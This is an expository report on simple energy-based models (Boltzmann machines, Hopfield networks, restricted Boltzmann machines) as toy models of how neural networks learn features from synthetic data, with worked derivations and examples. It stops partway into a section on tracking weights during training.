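# Simple energy-based models as toy models of feature learning in neural networks

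## Energy-based models and the idea of a toy model

An energy-based model is a probability distribution that assigns a number, the energy, to every possible data point. The lower a point's energy, the more likely the point is. This rule comes from statistical physics, where it gives the probability of each possible arrangement of a collection of atoms. Since the 1980s, machine-learning researchers have used it to build neural networks that learn from unlabelled examples. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, called weights, until points like the examples have low energy. The network can then generate new points of the same kind.

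The early networks of this sort are very small by current standards, and few people would now choose one to generate pictures. Researchers still study them because they can create a dataset whose structure they know in full, train a small energy-based model on it, and compare what the model learned with that structure. This comparison is not possible for a large language model trained on web text, because nobody knows the full structure of the text. Small networks trained on synthetic data therefore serve as toy models of how neural networks learn the regularities in their data. A model with two variables is enough to show most of the necessary ideas.

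### Two variables and one coupling

Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, give the general definition:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Here E is the energy function, which contains the learned parameters, and Z is the partition function, which is the sum (for continuous data, the integral) of exp(−E(x)) over every possible x. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add to one. Physicists call the result the Boltzmann distribution. They usually also divide the energy by a temperature, but machine-learning researchers can include that factor in the parameters.

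A small energy-based model has two variables, s_1 and s_2, each equal to +1 or −1. Physicists call such a variable a spin. The energy is E = −J s_1 s_2, where the coupling J is the only parameter. If J is positive, the two spins have lower energy when they agree. With J = 1, the whole distribution fits in a small table.

| s_1, s_2 | Energy | exp(−E) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | −1 | 2.718 | 0.440 |
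| −1, −1 | −1 | 2.718 | 0.440 |
| +1, −1 | +1 | 0.368 | 0.060 |
| −1, +1 | +1 | 0.368 | 0.060 |

The third column adds up to Z = 6.172. The correlation between the spins is the average of the product s_1 s_2, which is +1 in the agreeing states and −1 in the others. Here the average is 0.762. For any coupling J, the same calculation gives (e^J − e^−J) / (e^J + e^−J), which is tanh(J).

Four states are easy to sum over, but N spins have 2^N states. A black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, the size of the handwritten digits in the standard MNIST dataset, has 784 variables and so about 10^236 possible states, too many for any computer to sum over directly. Sampling methods rely instead on ratios of probabilities, which do not involve Z. For example, the energies in the table are enough to show that an agreeing state is e² ≈ 7.39 times as likely as a disagreeing one.

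### Learning as a difference of two averages

To fit J to data, one looks for the value that makes the observed examples most probable. The log-probability of one example is J s_1 s_2 − log Z. Averaged over the dataset, this becomes

L = J ⟨s_1 s_2⟩_data − log Z

where the angle brackets stand for an average. The derivative of the first term with respect to J is just the correlation in the data. For the second term, differentiating log Z gives the sum of s_1 s_2 exp(J s_1 s_2) over the four states, divided by Z, and that is the correlation under the model's own distribution. So

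dL/dJ = ⟨s_1 s_2⟩_data − ⟨s_1 s_2⟩_model

The data average is the positive phase of the gradient and the model average is the negative phase. The same derivation works for any energy function, with s_1 s_2 replaced by minus the derivative of the energy with respect to the parameter. The positive phase lowers the energy of the training examples, and the negative phase raises the energy of whatever the model currently generates.

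Suppose the data have a correlation of 0.9, meaning that the spins agree in 95 examples out of 100. Starting from J = 1, the gradient is 0.9 − 0.762 = 0.138. With a learning rate of 1, the first step moves J to 1.138 and raises the model's correlation to 0.814, which reduces the next gradient to 0.086. Learning stops when tanh(J) = 0.9, at J = artanh(0.9) = 1.47, where each agreeing state has probability 0.475 and each disagreeing state 0.025. Close to that point, each step removes about a fifth of the remaining error.

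After training, the model is guaranteed to match the data only on the one average for which it has a parameter, the correlation. If the 95 agreeing examples had been 80 cases of (+1, +1) and 15 of (−1, −1), the correlation would still be 0.9, learning would still stop at J = 1.47, and the model would still split its probability evenly between the two agreeing states. To capture the imbalance, it would need bias terms in the energy, of the form −b_1 s_1 − b_2 s_2. The form of the energy, which is fixed before training, therefore limits what the model can learn. The size of the dataset matters too. If there are only ten examples and all ten happen to agree, the best-fitting J is infinite and the model assigns zero probability to disagreement.

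Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski (1985), in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines*, derived this rule for networks of many on/off units with a weight on every connection. In their version, the change in a weight is proportional to the probability that both of its units are on while some units are fixed to the data, minus the probability that both are on while the network runs freely. They found it surprising that each weight needs only information about the two units it connects, even though the change improves the fit of the entire network. They also admitted that the algorithm was very slow. It is slow because the negative phase requires an average over all the states of the model. Decelle and Furtlehner (2020), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machine, recent advances and mean-field theory*, state that the computation this takes grows exponentially with the size of the system. In practice,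 researchers estimate the average from samples, which introduces errors.

### The Hopfield network

Three years before the Boltzmann machine, Hopfield (1982), in *Neural Networks and Physical Systems with Emergent Collective Computational Abilities*, had described a network that works as a memory. Give it a large enough part of a stored item and it returns the whole. A Hopfield network has N spins and a coupling for every pair:

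E = −Σ_{i<j} J_ij s_i s_j

The stored items are patterns, fixed lists of +1s and −1s. Here ξ_i^μ is entry i of pattern μ, and P is the number of patterns. Hebb's rule, the simplest way to store them, sets J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ. Two spins that take the same value in most patterns get a positive coupling, and two that usually differ get a negative one.

Why this makes a memory becomes clear once the energy is in terms of overlaps. The overlap between a state s and a pattern is

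m_μ = (1/N) Σ_i ξ_i^μ s_i

If the state and the pattern agree on 90 of 100 entries, the overlap is (90 − 10)/100 = 0.8. Perfect agreement gives 1, a complete reversal gives −1, and two unrelated lists land near zero, typically within about 1/√N of it, or 0.1 for a hundred entries. (For vectors of arbitrary real numbers one also divides by their lengths.) Putting Hebb's rule into the energy and collecting terms gives

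E = −(N/2) Σ_μ m_μ² + P/2

States that resemble a stored pattern have low energy, so a network that starts near one and keeps flipping spins to lower its energy settles into that pattern. Because the overlaps are squared in the energy, the reverse of each pattern is also a low-energy state. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (Thériault, 2025) explains that this works only while the number of patterns is below a threshold proportional to N, and that past it the network typically no longer settles on anything meaningful.

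So far the Hopfield network has learned nothing, since its designer wrote the patterns in by formula. It becomes a learner if we use its energy to define a Boltzmann distribution, treat the patterns as unknown parameters, and look for the patterns that best fit a set of examples. It is then a special case of a more flexible machine.

### Restricted Boltzmann machines

A restricted Boltzmann machine, or RBM, has two groups of units. The visible units v_i hold the data, one unit per pixel or per measured variable. The hidden units h_a correspond to nothing in the dataset. Connections run only between the groups, so with biases left out the energy is

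E(v, h) = −Σ_i Σ_a v_i w_ia h_a

Each hidden unit has a weight vector, which lists its connections to all the visible units. A data point that lines up with that vector pushes the hidden unit to a high value, which then pushes the visible units towards the vector. The hidden unit thus represents a joint regularity among many visible variables. Ackley and colleagues explained why such units are useful with an example. If the states of three visible units must always have even parity, pairwise couplings among them cannot enforce the rule, but a network with a hidden unit can.

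The two-layer design goes back to Smolensky's *Information Processing in Dynamical Systems* (1986). He called his network "harmonium" and worked with "harmony", which is minus the energy. He deliberately left out connections within a layer. A general Boltzmann machine can do more with fewer units, he conceded, but a theorist may be unable to tell how, so he preferred a simpler network with more hidden units. Without these connections, the hidden units are independent of one another once the visible units are fixed, and vice versa, so one can sample a whole layer at once.

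The learning rule is the one from the two-spin model with v_i h_a in place of s_1 s_2:

dL/dw_ia = ⟨v_i h_a⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_a⟩_model

The data contain no values for the hidden units, so the positive phase has to fill them in using the current weights. Both averages therefore depend on the model. Ackley and colleagues pointed out that gradient learning can then get stuck at a poor solution, which cannot happen without hidden units, because there may be several ways of using the hidden units to represent the same data.

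What connects the RBM to the Hopfield network is a short integral. Let the visible units be ±1 and let each hidden unit be a real number that, in the absence of any connections, follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. To find the probability of the visible units alone, one integrates over every possible value of the hidden ones. For a single hidden unit with total input x = Σ_i w_i v_i the integral is

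∫ exp(−h²/2 + h x) dh = √(2π) exp(x²/2)

With several hidden units these factors multiply, which gives

p(v) ∝ exp( ½ Σ_a (Σ_i w_ia v_i)² )

Expanding the square gives products v_i v_j with coefficient Σ_a w_ia w_ja, plus terms in v_i², which only add a constant because v_i² always equals 1. This is a Hopfield network with couplings J_ij = Σ_a w_ia w_ja. Setting w_ia = ξ_i^a / √N recovers Hebb's rule exactly. The Hopfield network's patterns are the RBM's weight vectors, up to scale, with one hidden unit per pattern. The two-spin model is the smallest example, where a single hidden unit with weights (1, 1) gives J = 1 and the probabilities in the table above.

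*On the equivalence of Hopfield Networks and Boltzmann Machines* (2011) established this correspondence for what it calls a "hybrid" Boltzmann machine, in which one layer is binary and the other continuous. *Neural Networks retrieving Boolean patterns in a sea of Gaussian ones* (2017) notes that the partition functions of the two standard models coincide only for Gaussian hidden units, although analogous equivalences hold between generalised versions. If the hidden units are ±1 instead, summing over each one gives a factor of 2cosh(x) rather than exp(x²/2). The logarithm of cosh(x) contains fourth and higher powers of x, so an RBM with ±1 hidden units can represent dependences among four or more variables at once, while one with Gaussian hidden units can represent only pairwise dependences.

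A Gaussian-hidden RBM trained on data from a Hopfield network can fit perfectly and still have weights that differ from the network's patterns. The distribution of the visible units depends on the weights only through the sums Σ_a w_ia w_ja, and many sets of weights share the same sums. In the two-spin case, the weights (2, 0.5) give the same distribution as (1, 1). A more serious example is a network with two patterns, A and B, at right angles to each other. An RBM whose weight vectors point along A + B and A − B, with the appropriate length, defines the same distribution as one whose weight vectors point along A and B. Each weight vector in the first RBM has an overlap of only 0.71 with either pattern, so a researcher who looked only at the overlaps would report mediocre learning even though the model fits perfectly.

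The same freedom appears in the other direction. *On the mapping between Hopfield networks and Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2021) starts from a Hopfield network that stores correlated patterns using the more elaborate projection rule, and converts it into an RBM with one Gaussian hidden unit per pattern. Under that rule the couplings depend only on the space that the patterns span, so any set of perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same space can serve as the weights. Binary hidden units remove most of this ambiguity, leaving only the harmless freedom to swap hidden units or to flip the sign of a hidden unit and all its weights together.

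### Features

The literature uses the word "feature" in two ways. Thériault uses it for the components of the data, such as the brightness of a pixel, and Smolensky uses it for his visible variables. In most discussions of what neural networks learn, and in the rest of this report, a feature is a regularity in the data that the trained weights encode. In the two-spin model, the feature is the spins' tendency to agree, which J encodes. In an RBM, it may be a pattern that the data cluster around, a direction in which they vary a lot, or an interaction among several variables.

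Under this definition, a feature has a part in the data and a part in the weights, and a network has learned the feature when the two match. When the feature is a vector, researchers usually measure the match by overlap. As the example with A and B shows, low overlap with an individual pattern is weak evidence of failure unless the researcher has also checked whether the weights span the right space.

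### Phase transitions

When a magnet is heated smoothly past a certain temperature, its atoms stop lining up and it abruptly loses its magnetism. A phase transition is a change of this kind in the collective behaviour of a system, and it becomes sharp only as the number of parts grows. The two-spin model has no phase transition, because its correlation tanh(J) rises gradually from 0 towards 1 as J increases, with no threshold.

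A Hopfield network with a single pattern does have one, and it is simple enough to work out. Let the couplings be J_ij = (K/N) ξ_i ξ_j, where K sets their overall strength. If the current state has overlap m with the pattern, each spin is subject to a pull of size K m towards its own entry in the pattern. A spin under that pull agrees with its entry to an average degree tanh(K m). But the average degree of agreement is the overlap itself, so for large N the two have to be consistent:

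m = tanh(K m)

When K is at most 1, the only solution is m = 0, and samples from the model do not resemble the pattern. Above 1, two new solutions appear, one for the pattern and one for its reverse. The overlap is ±0.66 at K = 1.2 and ±0.86 at K = 1.5. Physicists call the state above the threshold condensation because the samples bunch along one direction.

The regimes on either side of the threshold are easier to tell apart in larger systems. At K = 0.5, the chance overlap with the pattern is around 0.14 for 100 spins and around 0.014 for 10,000. At K = 1.5, the overlap is near 0.86 for both sizes.

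K matters for learning because, in the RBM with one Gaussian hidden unit, it is the squared length of the weight vector. If training keeps lengthening this vector, K will eventually pass 1, and the samples will change qualitatively within a short stretch of training even though the weights change gradually. Thériault describes neural networks as passing between regimes of data representation as their properties and those of the training data change, much as matter passes between gas, liquid and solid.

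### Why the data have to be simple too

In physics, a toy model is a simplified description of something that nature has already fixed. Liu argues in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?* that the term needs a new definition in machine learning, because machine learning researchers control the data as well as the network. Either one can be simple or complex, and Liu counts every combination as a toy model except a complex network on complex data. Most work on small energy-based models uses simple networks and simple data.

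Simple data and a small network make a toy model's results easier to check. If the data are photographs, nobody can say which features the network should have found, so researchers cannot measure the overlap between those features and the learned ones. If the network is large, there is seldom an exact calculation to compare with the experiment, and a surprising result could come from the network, the training procedure or a bug. Researchers often generate simple data with one energy-based model, the teacher, and train a second, the student, on those examples. They then know the true weights and can change one property of the problem at a time.

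Physicists' precedent for a toy model is the Ising model, a grid of spins in which only neighbours interact. It leaves out nearly everything about real magnets but still has the transition described above. Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, find it hard to imagine a graduate course in statistical physics without it, since teachers try out each new concept on it. Hopfield similarly claimed that the collective properties of his own network are only weakly sensitive to the details of the modelling. If that were true of feature learning in general, results from toy models would carry over to large networks with little further work. But Hopfield was writing about memory in a network whose couplings follow a formula, and researchers have to test whether the same robustness holds for features that a network learns by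 training.

Liu reports the standard objection that what works in the toy model may fail in the real one, or may work there for entirely different reasons. Dai and Du show that many current systems are formally energy-based models, including autoregressive models, which generate output one piece at a time, as most large language models do. This does little to answer the objection, because any distribution that gives every point a positive probability has an energy, namely −log p(x). Two systems can therefore both be energy-based without learning in a similar way. Liu instead proposes moving from the toy towards the real system by changing one thing at a time and watching for when the behaviour changes.

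Three questions remain. The first is which features a small energy-based model learns from data of known structure, in what order, and from how many examples. The second is what we can learn from those features about generalisation, since a model can fit its training examples closely and still represent the underlying distribution poorly. The third, and the hardest to settle, is how much of this holds in networks that are millions of times larger and are trained on data nobody designed.

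## Choosing the data and the model that learns them

A study of feature learning in a small energy-based model starts with choosing a generator for the data and a model to learn from them. These choices depend on each other. A model with parameters only for pairs of variables cannot show how a network learns a dependence among three variables, and if the data contain no pattern, there is nothing to measure an overlap against. Most researchers begin with a single planted pattern and add structure only when their question needs it.

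### One pattern

The Hopfield network with a single pattern, which physicists call the Mattis model, is the simplest generator with anything to learn in it. Its samples are lists v of N spins with probability

p(v) = (1/Z) exp( (β/2N) (Σ_i ξ_i v_i)² )

where ξ is the pattern and β is the inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the samples follow it. Since β plays the same role as K did in the single-pattern Hopfield network above, the samples gather around ξ and −ξ when β is greater than 1, and their overlap with the pattern solves m = tanh(βm).

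For β = 1.5, we can solve the equation by starting from m = 1 and applying tanh(1.5m) repeatedly, which gives 0.905, 0.876, 0.865, 0.861 and so on, settling at 0.859. A typical sample therefore agrees with ξ or −ξ in about 93% of its entries. For large N, an easy way to produce such samples is to choose ξ or −ξ with equal probability, then flip each entry independently with probability 0.07.

The pattern is also the leading principal direction of these data. A principal direction is an eigenvector of the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of variables varies together, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the data along it. Each spin averages zero here, because the two clusters are equally likely. Within a cluster the spins are independent, with averages ±mξ_i, so the covariance of spins i and j is m²ξ_iξ_j, whichever cluster the sample comes from. Each spin's variance is 1. The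 whole matrix is

C = (1 − m²) I + m² ξξᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying C by ξ gives (1 − m² + m²N) ξ, because ξᵀξ = N. Multiplying it by any vector perpendicular to ξ gives (1 − m²) times that vector. With N = 1000, the variance is about 737 along the pattern and 0.26 in every other direction.

In *Cascade of phase transitions in the training of Energy-based models*, Bachtis, Biroli and colleagues (2024) use the Mattis model to study how an RBM's weights turn towards one known vector, ξ, during training. They can calculate this by hand because the averages in both phases of the gradient have simple expressions for large N. However, the Mattis model is a poor test of whether a network is needed, because principal component analysis, the standard method of computing the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, finds ξ just as well.

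The inverse temperature also controls how hard the pattern is to learn. Below β = 1 the two clusters merge, and the pattern appears only as a direction of higher variance, 1/(1 − β) compared with 1 elsewhere. At β = 0.5 this variance is 2, which is easy to miss in a small, noisy sample. Barra, Genovese and colleagues (2017), in *Phase transitions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines with generic priors*, trained an RBM on 100 samples of 1,000 spins from a two-pattern network above the threshold, and its weights quickly aligned with the patterns. Below the threshold, they found that the student needs a number of samples proportional to N.

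### Two correlated patterns

With several patterns the generator is the full Hopfield network:

p(v) = (1/Z) exp( (β/2N) Σ_a (Σ_i ξ_i^a v_i)² )

Random patterns are nearly perpendicular to each other, but the features of real data often overlap. Bachtis and colleagues therefore use two patterns whose overlap κ they can set exactly.

For N = 1000 and κ = 0.4, the construction goes as follows. Fill the first 700 entries of a vector η¹ with random +1s and −1s and the other 300 with zeros. Fill the last 300 entries of η² with random +1s and −1s and the first 700 with zeros. (In general the two parts have N(1 + κ)/2 and N(1 − κ)/2 entries.) Then set

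ξ¹ = η¹ + η² and ξ² = η¹ − η²

Every entry in both patterns is +1 or −1. The patterns agree on the first 700 entries and disagree on the last 300, so their overlap is (700 − 300)/1000 = 0.4, as intended.

To find the principal directions, put these patterns into the exponent. The cross terms cancel:

(ξ¹·v)² + (ξ²·v)² = 2(η¹·v)² + 2(η²·v)²

Since η¹ involves only the first 700 spins and η² only the last 300, the distribution splits into two independent Mattis models, one on each block. Their effective inverse temperatures, β(1 + κ) and β(1 − κ), are 2.8 and 1.2 at β = 2. Solving the tanh equation for each block gives overlaps of 0.992 and 0.659. The variance is then about 689 along η¹ (0.992² × 700), about 131 along η², and below 1 in every other direction.

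So the principal directions are η¹ and η². Because ξ¹ + ξ² = 2η¹ and ξ¹ − ξ² = 2η², they are the sum and difference of the patterns, up to scale, and neither is a pattern. The leading direction, η¹, has a normalised overlap of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 with both patterns. A researcher who compared it only with ξ¹ might report that the method had nearly recovered the first pattern, when it had found the component that both patterns share.

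The samples cluster around the patterns. Each block independently follows its half of the construction or the reverse, which gives four clusters, at ξ¹, ξ², −ξ¹ and −ξ². Plotted with η¹ and η² as the axes, the clusters lie at the corners of a rectangle. The covariance matrix determines the axes but not the corners, because a single cloud of points stretched along the same two axes could have the same covariance.

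Bachtis and colleagues find that the weights learned by an RBM with Gaussian hidden units match ξ¹ and ξ² only up to a rotation in the plane they span. The RBM has the same freedom here as in the earlier example with A + B and A − B.

The value β = 1.5, which worked well for a single pattern, is too low to produce four clusters from two patterns. It gives the second block an effective inverse temperature of 0.9, below the threshold. The samples then form only two clusters, around η¹ and −η¹, and the last 300 spins merely vary more than usual along η². Someone who expected four clusters would wrongly blame the student. According to Bachtis and colleagues, four clusters require a temperature below 1 − κ, which here means β above 1.67.

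Correlation between the patterns also lets the experimenter study which feature a network learns first. When κ = 0, the two variances are equal, so which pair of perpendicular directions in the plane principal component analysis returns depends only on chance fluctuations in the sample. When κ = 0.4, the shared part has over five times the variance of the difference, so the experimenter can predict the order in which the network will learn them before training, then check it.

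### Weak directions in noise

In both Hopfield examples, the variance along a feature grows with N, so the feature is hard to miss in a large system. Statisticians who want to know when a feature is barely detectable use the spiked covariance model instead. In the version with equal strengths used by Xu, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2025), in *Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, one example is

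x = (λ/√N) Σ_a u_a w_a + z

The vectors w_a are the planted directions, each of length about √N, and z is standard Gaussian noise. The coefficients u_a are random numbers with variance 1, redrawn for each example, and λ is the strength of the signal. When the planted directions are perpendicular to each other, the variance is 1 + λ² along each of them and 1 in any direction perpendicular to all of them. With λ = 1, these variances are 2 and 1 for any N.

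The experimenter knows the planted directions, their number and their strength, and can draw each example exactly in one step. The model is therefore well suited to finding which combinations of λ and the sample ratio (the number of examples M divided by N) allow the learned weights to line up with the planted directions at all.

If u_a is Gaussian, the data are Gaussian and the covariance matrix describes them completely. If u_a is +1 or −1, the data form two overlapping clusters along each direction, centred at −λ and +λ. The covariance is the same in both cases, so comparing the two datasets can test whether a learner uses anything beyond the covariance.

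A teacher RBM is a more flexible generator. The experimenter picks its weights W and draws examples from

p(v) = (1/Z) P(v) ⟨ exp( (β/√N) Σ_i Σ_a v_i w_ia h_a ) ⟩_h

P(v) is the distribution the visible units would have without any connections, and the average is taken over the distribution the hidden units would have without them. The known structure is the complete set of weights. The experimenter can change the number of hidden units, the correlations between weight vectors and the type of unit, and see what happens when the student differs from the teacher in one of these.

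Xu and colleagues show that the spiked covariance model with u_a = ±1 is itself a teacher RBM. The noise is Gaussian, so the probability of x given the coefficients is proportional to exp(−½|x − (λ/√N) Σ_a u_a w_a|²). Expanding the square gives −½|x|², which describes ordinary Gaussian visible units, and (λ/√N) Σ_a u_a w_a·x, which is the energy of an RBM with hidden units u_a and inverse temperature λ. The remaining term, −(λ²/2N)|Σ_a u_a w_a|², is constant when the directions are perpendicular and every u_a is ±1, so the partition function absorbs it. What statisticians have proved about spiked data therefore also applies to data from this kind of RBM.

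Results for one kind of student do not automatically apply to another. Xu and colleagues point out that most earlier theory on teacher and student RBMs assumed a student whose weights are drawn at random from the Bayesian posterior, the distribution over weights given the examples. In practice, people train RBMs by gradient ascent on the likelihood, which leads to qualitatively different predictions. When two studies with the same teacher disagree, the first thing to compare is how the students were trained.

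### Interactions among three spins

None of the Hopfield data needs more than pairwise couplings. The 3-spin model has no pairwise couplings at all:

E(v) = −Σ_{i<j<k} T_ijk v_i v_j v_k

The easiest case to understand has three spins and T = 1. The four states whose product is +1 have probability 0.220 each, and the four whose product is −1 have probability 0.030 each. The average of v_1v_2v_3 is tanh(1) = 0.762, but the average of each spin is zero, as is the average product of any two. The covariance matrix is therefore the identity, the same as for three fair coins, so principal component analysis finds no structure even though the data are far from random.

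In *Training Energy-Based Models with Non-MCMC Samplers and Efficient Temperature Estimation*, Kubo and Goto (2026) used ten spins and drew a coupling for each of the 120 triples from a Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of about 0.35. Ten spins have only 1,024 states, so Kubo and Goto computed the probability of every state and drew 9,600 exact samples. They repeated this for ten sets of couplings. Some pairwise correlations appear anyway because so many triples overlap. Two triples that share two spins tend to correlate the other two, since the product of v_1v_2v_3 and v_1v_2v_4 is v_3v_4.

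The experimenter knows every coupling and the exact probability of every state, but has no pattern to compare with a weight vector, so the natural measure is the distance between the data's distribution and the model's. Kubo and Goto used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average over the data of the logarithm of the ratio of the data's probability to the model's. It is zero for a perfect fit.

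A Boltzmann machine with only visible units fitted worst, an RBM with five hidden units fitted better, and a semi-restricted machine, which is an RBM with extra couplings between its visible units, fitted best. Kubo and Goto attribute the fully visible machine's poor fit to its having only pairwise couplings. The parameter counts support this explanation, since that machine has 55 parameters and the RBM has 65, too small a difference to be the obvious cause. The semi-restricted machine has 110 parameters, so its lead over the RBM is harder to interpret. Kubo and Goto also measure fit on the training samples, which favours larger models, though the effect should be small with 9,600 samples of ten spins.

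An RBM without biases would have failed on this dataset because it cannot represent a three-way coupling, however many hidden units it has. A ±1 hidden unit with total input x adds log cosh(x) to the log-probability, and this term contains only even powers of x. With a bias c, the term becomes log cosh(x + c), which also contains x³. Kubo and Goto's RBMs had biases, but many theoretical papers leave them out to simplify the calculations.

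### Comparing the learners

A learner that is simple enough for an exact theory usually cannot represent some of the structure in the datasets above.

| Learner | What theory can solve | What the model cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| RBM, binary hidden units | Large N with a small, fixed number of hidden units | Nothing in principle, given enough hidden units and biases |
| RBM, Gaussian hidden units | Large N with a few patterns | Couplings among three or more variables |
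| Fully visible Boltzmann machine | Small N, by listing all states | Couplings among three or more variables |
| Spherical Boltzmann machine | Learned couplings, training and samples at large N | Anything about the data except their covariance |

**Gaussian hidden units.** An RBM with Gaussian hidden units cannot adjust higher-order correlations separately from pairwise ones. Bachtis and colleagues make the stronger statement that it cannot reproduce higher-order correlations. However, when trained on the Mattis data at β = 1.5, it gives the right average for a product of four spins (m⁴ ≈ 0.54 after allowing for the signs of the pattern), because that average follows from the pairwise energy. If the four-spin averages in the data do not follow from the pairs, no choice of weights will fit them. The advantages of Gaussian hidden units are that one per pattern is enough and the equations for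 the weights are short. If the visible units are Gaussian too, the whole model is a single Gaussian distribution. Xu and colleagues note that learning then essentially reduces to a singular value decomposition of the data, the same calculation as principal component analysis, and such a model cannot form separate clusters.

**Binary hidden units.** These can represent couplings of every order, but they are less convenient even for simple patterns. If the weights are of order 1/√N, a hidden unit limited to ±1 can bias each visible spin only by about 1/√N, whereas a Gaussian hidden unit can grow to around √N and bias every spin strongly. To get the same condensation, as Bachtis and colleagues explain, the binary machine has to spread each pattern over a number of hidden units proportional to N. Barra and colleagues study a family of units that lies between the two types. A hidden unit in this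 family is the sum of a ±1 variable and a Gaussian one, with a parameter Ω for the Gaussian share of the variance, and it contributes

u(x) = Ωx²/2 + log cosh(√(1 − Ω) x)

to the log-probability. At Ω = 1 this is the Hopfield network's quadratic term, and at Ω = 0 it is the term for a binary unit. A researcher can therefore start where the theory is simple and increase the binary share step by step.

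Xu and colleagues recovered much of the lost solvability for RBMs with few hidden units. They proved that, as N grows and the number of hidden units stays fixed, one can replace the likelihood with a simpler expression whose negative phase involves an average over the hidden units alone. One can still compute that average exactly with about 20 hidden units. If they are binary, the average is a sum over about a million states instead of 2^N. The result holds for any dataset, but not for an RBM whose hidden layer grows with its visible layer, as in many applications.

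**Fully visible machines.** A machine without hidden units has a separate coupling for every pair of variables. Gradient-based training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, but for N = 1000 it has to learn 499,500 couplings, compared with 2,000 weights in an RBM with two hidden units. Finding the features also requires computing the eigenvectors of the learned coupling matrix, whereas the RBM's weight vectors give the features directly, at least up to rotation.

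**Spherical machines.** Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026) go furthest towards a solvable model in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*. They let the variables take any real values whose squares add up to N, instead of only ±1, so the data lie on a sphere. The energy is E(x) = −½ xᵀWx, where W is a symmetric matrix of couplings. The average energy of the training examples depends on the data only through the averages of x_i x_j, so the model can learn nothing beyond the covariance. Because rotating a sphere leaves it unchanged, the partition function depends only on the eigenvalues of W. For large N, they could therefore work out the trained couplings, the course of training and the quality of the samples in one theory. They use non-rigorous methods from statistical physics and check the results against simulations, whereas Xu and colleagues give proofs.

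The spherical constraint matters because, as Tulinski and colleagues stress, a plain Gaussian model with the same quadratic energy would have no condensation transition. But the spherical model can't fully capture the two-pattern data. On a sphere, a quadratic energy is lowest at the leading eigenvector of W and at its negative (or along a whole circle or larger set if the leading eigenvalue is repeated), so the model can form two clusters but never four. It can learn η¹ and η², but not that the samples gather at ξ¹ and ξ². This limitation matters less in Tulinski and colleagues' own tests, where the teacher has a single planted direction.

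### Why independent inputs fell out of use

In much of the older theory of neural networks, each input was a list of independent Gaussian numbers, and a fixed random network, called the teacher, labeled it. The only structure was in the relation between inputs and labels, which was enough to study how a student network learns a rule. An energy-based model usually gets no labels, and the energy that best fits independent inputs has no couplings, so there is no feature to learn.

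Goldt, Mézard and colleagues (2020), in *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks*, first circulated in 2019, argued that independent inputs were inadequate even for networks trained with labels, because real inputs are strongly correlated. Estimates cited there put the images of MNIST on a curved surface of about 14 dimensions within a space of 784, and those of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, on one of about 35 dimensions within 3,072. Their hidden manifold model imitates this. To make one input, draw D independent Gaussian coordinates c_r, combine D fixed feature vectors F_r with those coordinates as coefficients, and apply a nonlinear function f to each entry:

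x_i = f( (1/√D) Σ_r c_r F_ri )

The label depends on the coordinates c_r, not directly on x. If f is the identity, D is small and the inputs include added noise, they follow a spiked covariance model.

The model was useful to theorists because it could be analysed exactly even though its inputs are correlated and non-Gaussian. As N and D grow in proportion, the weighted sums of the inputs that reach the student's hidden units become jointly Gaussian, and f matters only through the averages of f(u), u f(u) and f(u)² for a standard Gaussian u. If f is the sign function, these averages are 0, 0.80 and 1. Goldt and colleagues also trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a similar set of clothing images, and found that the networks learned increasingly complex functions as training went on, as they do on the hidden manifold.

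However, the analysis requires that no weight vector of the student have an overlap of more than order 1/√N with any single feature vector. This is reasonable when there are hundreds of features, each with a small effect, but it excludes a student that has aligned with one of them, which limits the analysis's value for studying feature learning. For questions about individual features, data with a few planted directions or patterns is the better choice, even though it looks less like photographs.

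### What to fix before training

The known features and the criterion for success are worth writing down in advance. In the two-pattern dataset, the known features are ξ¹ and ξ², the principal directions η¹ and η², and the four cluster centres. With Gaussian hidden units, success should mean a high overlap with the plane of the patterns and samples that form the four clusters.

The next choice is the sample ratio, the number of examples per variable. With N = 1000 variables and a ratio of 2, there are 2,000 examples. To test whether a sudden change in the results is a phase transition, one repeats the experiment at other sizes with the same ratio, such as 500 examples at N = 250 and 8,000 at N = 4000, and checks whether the change gets sharper as N grows. Keeping 2,000 examples at every size would change the ratio as well as the size, which would mix their effects.

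The number of hidden units can differ from the number of planted features, and Xu and colleagues deliberately allow this. A single Gaussian hidden unit can produce only two of the four clusters. With five hidden units, several weight vectors lie in the same plane, and their individual overlaps become harder to interpret. Two hidden units are the natural starting point, and any other number is a separate experiment. Whether to include biases is also a choice to make at this stage, for the reason illustrated by the 3-spin model.

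Finally, the experiment needs a control dataset with the structure removed. The simplest way to make one is to shuffle each variable's values independently across the examples, which preserves every variable's average but destroys the dependences between variables. The control is necessary because a finite sample of pure noise also has a leading principal direction. For 2,000 examples of 1,000 independent spins, random matrix theory predicts a sample variance of about 2.9 along that direction, although the true variance is 1 in every direction. A student can line up with that direction too, and without the control this alignment could easily be mistaken for a learned feature.

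For three-way interactions, shuffling removes too much because it also destroys the pairwise correlations. A better control is to fit a fully visible Boltzmann machine to the data and draw new samples from it. These samples have the same averages and pairwise correlations as the data, up to fitting and sampling error, but no three-way couplings. If a student with hidden units beats the fully visible machine by as much on this control as on the original data, its advantage comes from something other than the three-way interactions, such as its extra parameters.

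## Following features as they are learned

To follow features as a model learns them, researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, throughout training. At each checkpoint, they measure how closely the weights and the model's samples align with the planted structure. The likelihood alone is a poor guide because the partition function makes it hard to compute, and because researchers can't tell from a single number which of several features has improved.

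### What to measure at a checkpoint

The weights form a matrix W with one row per visible unit and one column per hidden unit. The singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = Σ_α σ_α u_α q_αᵀ

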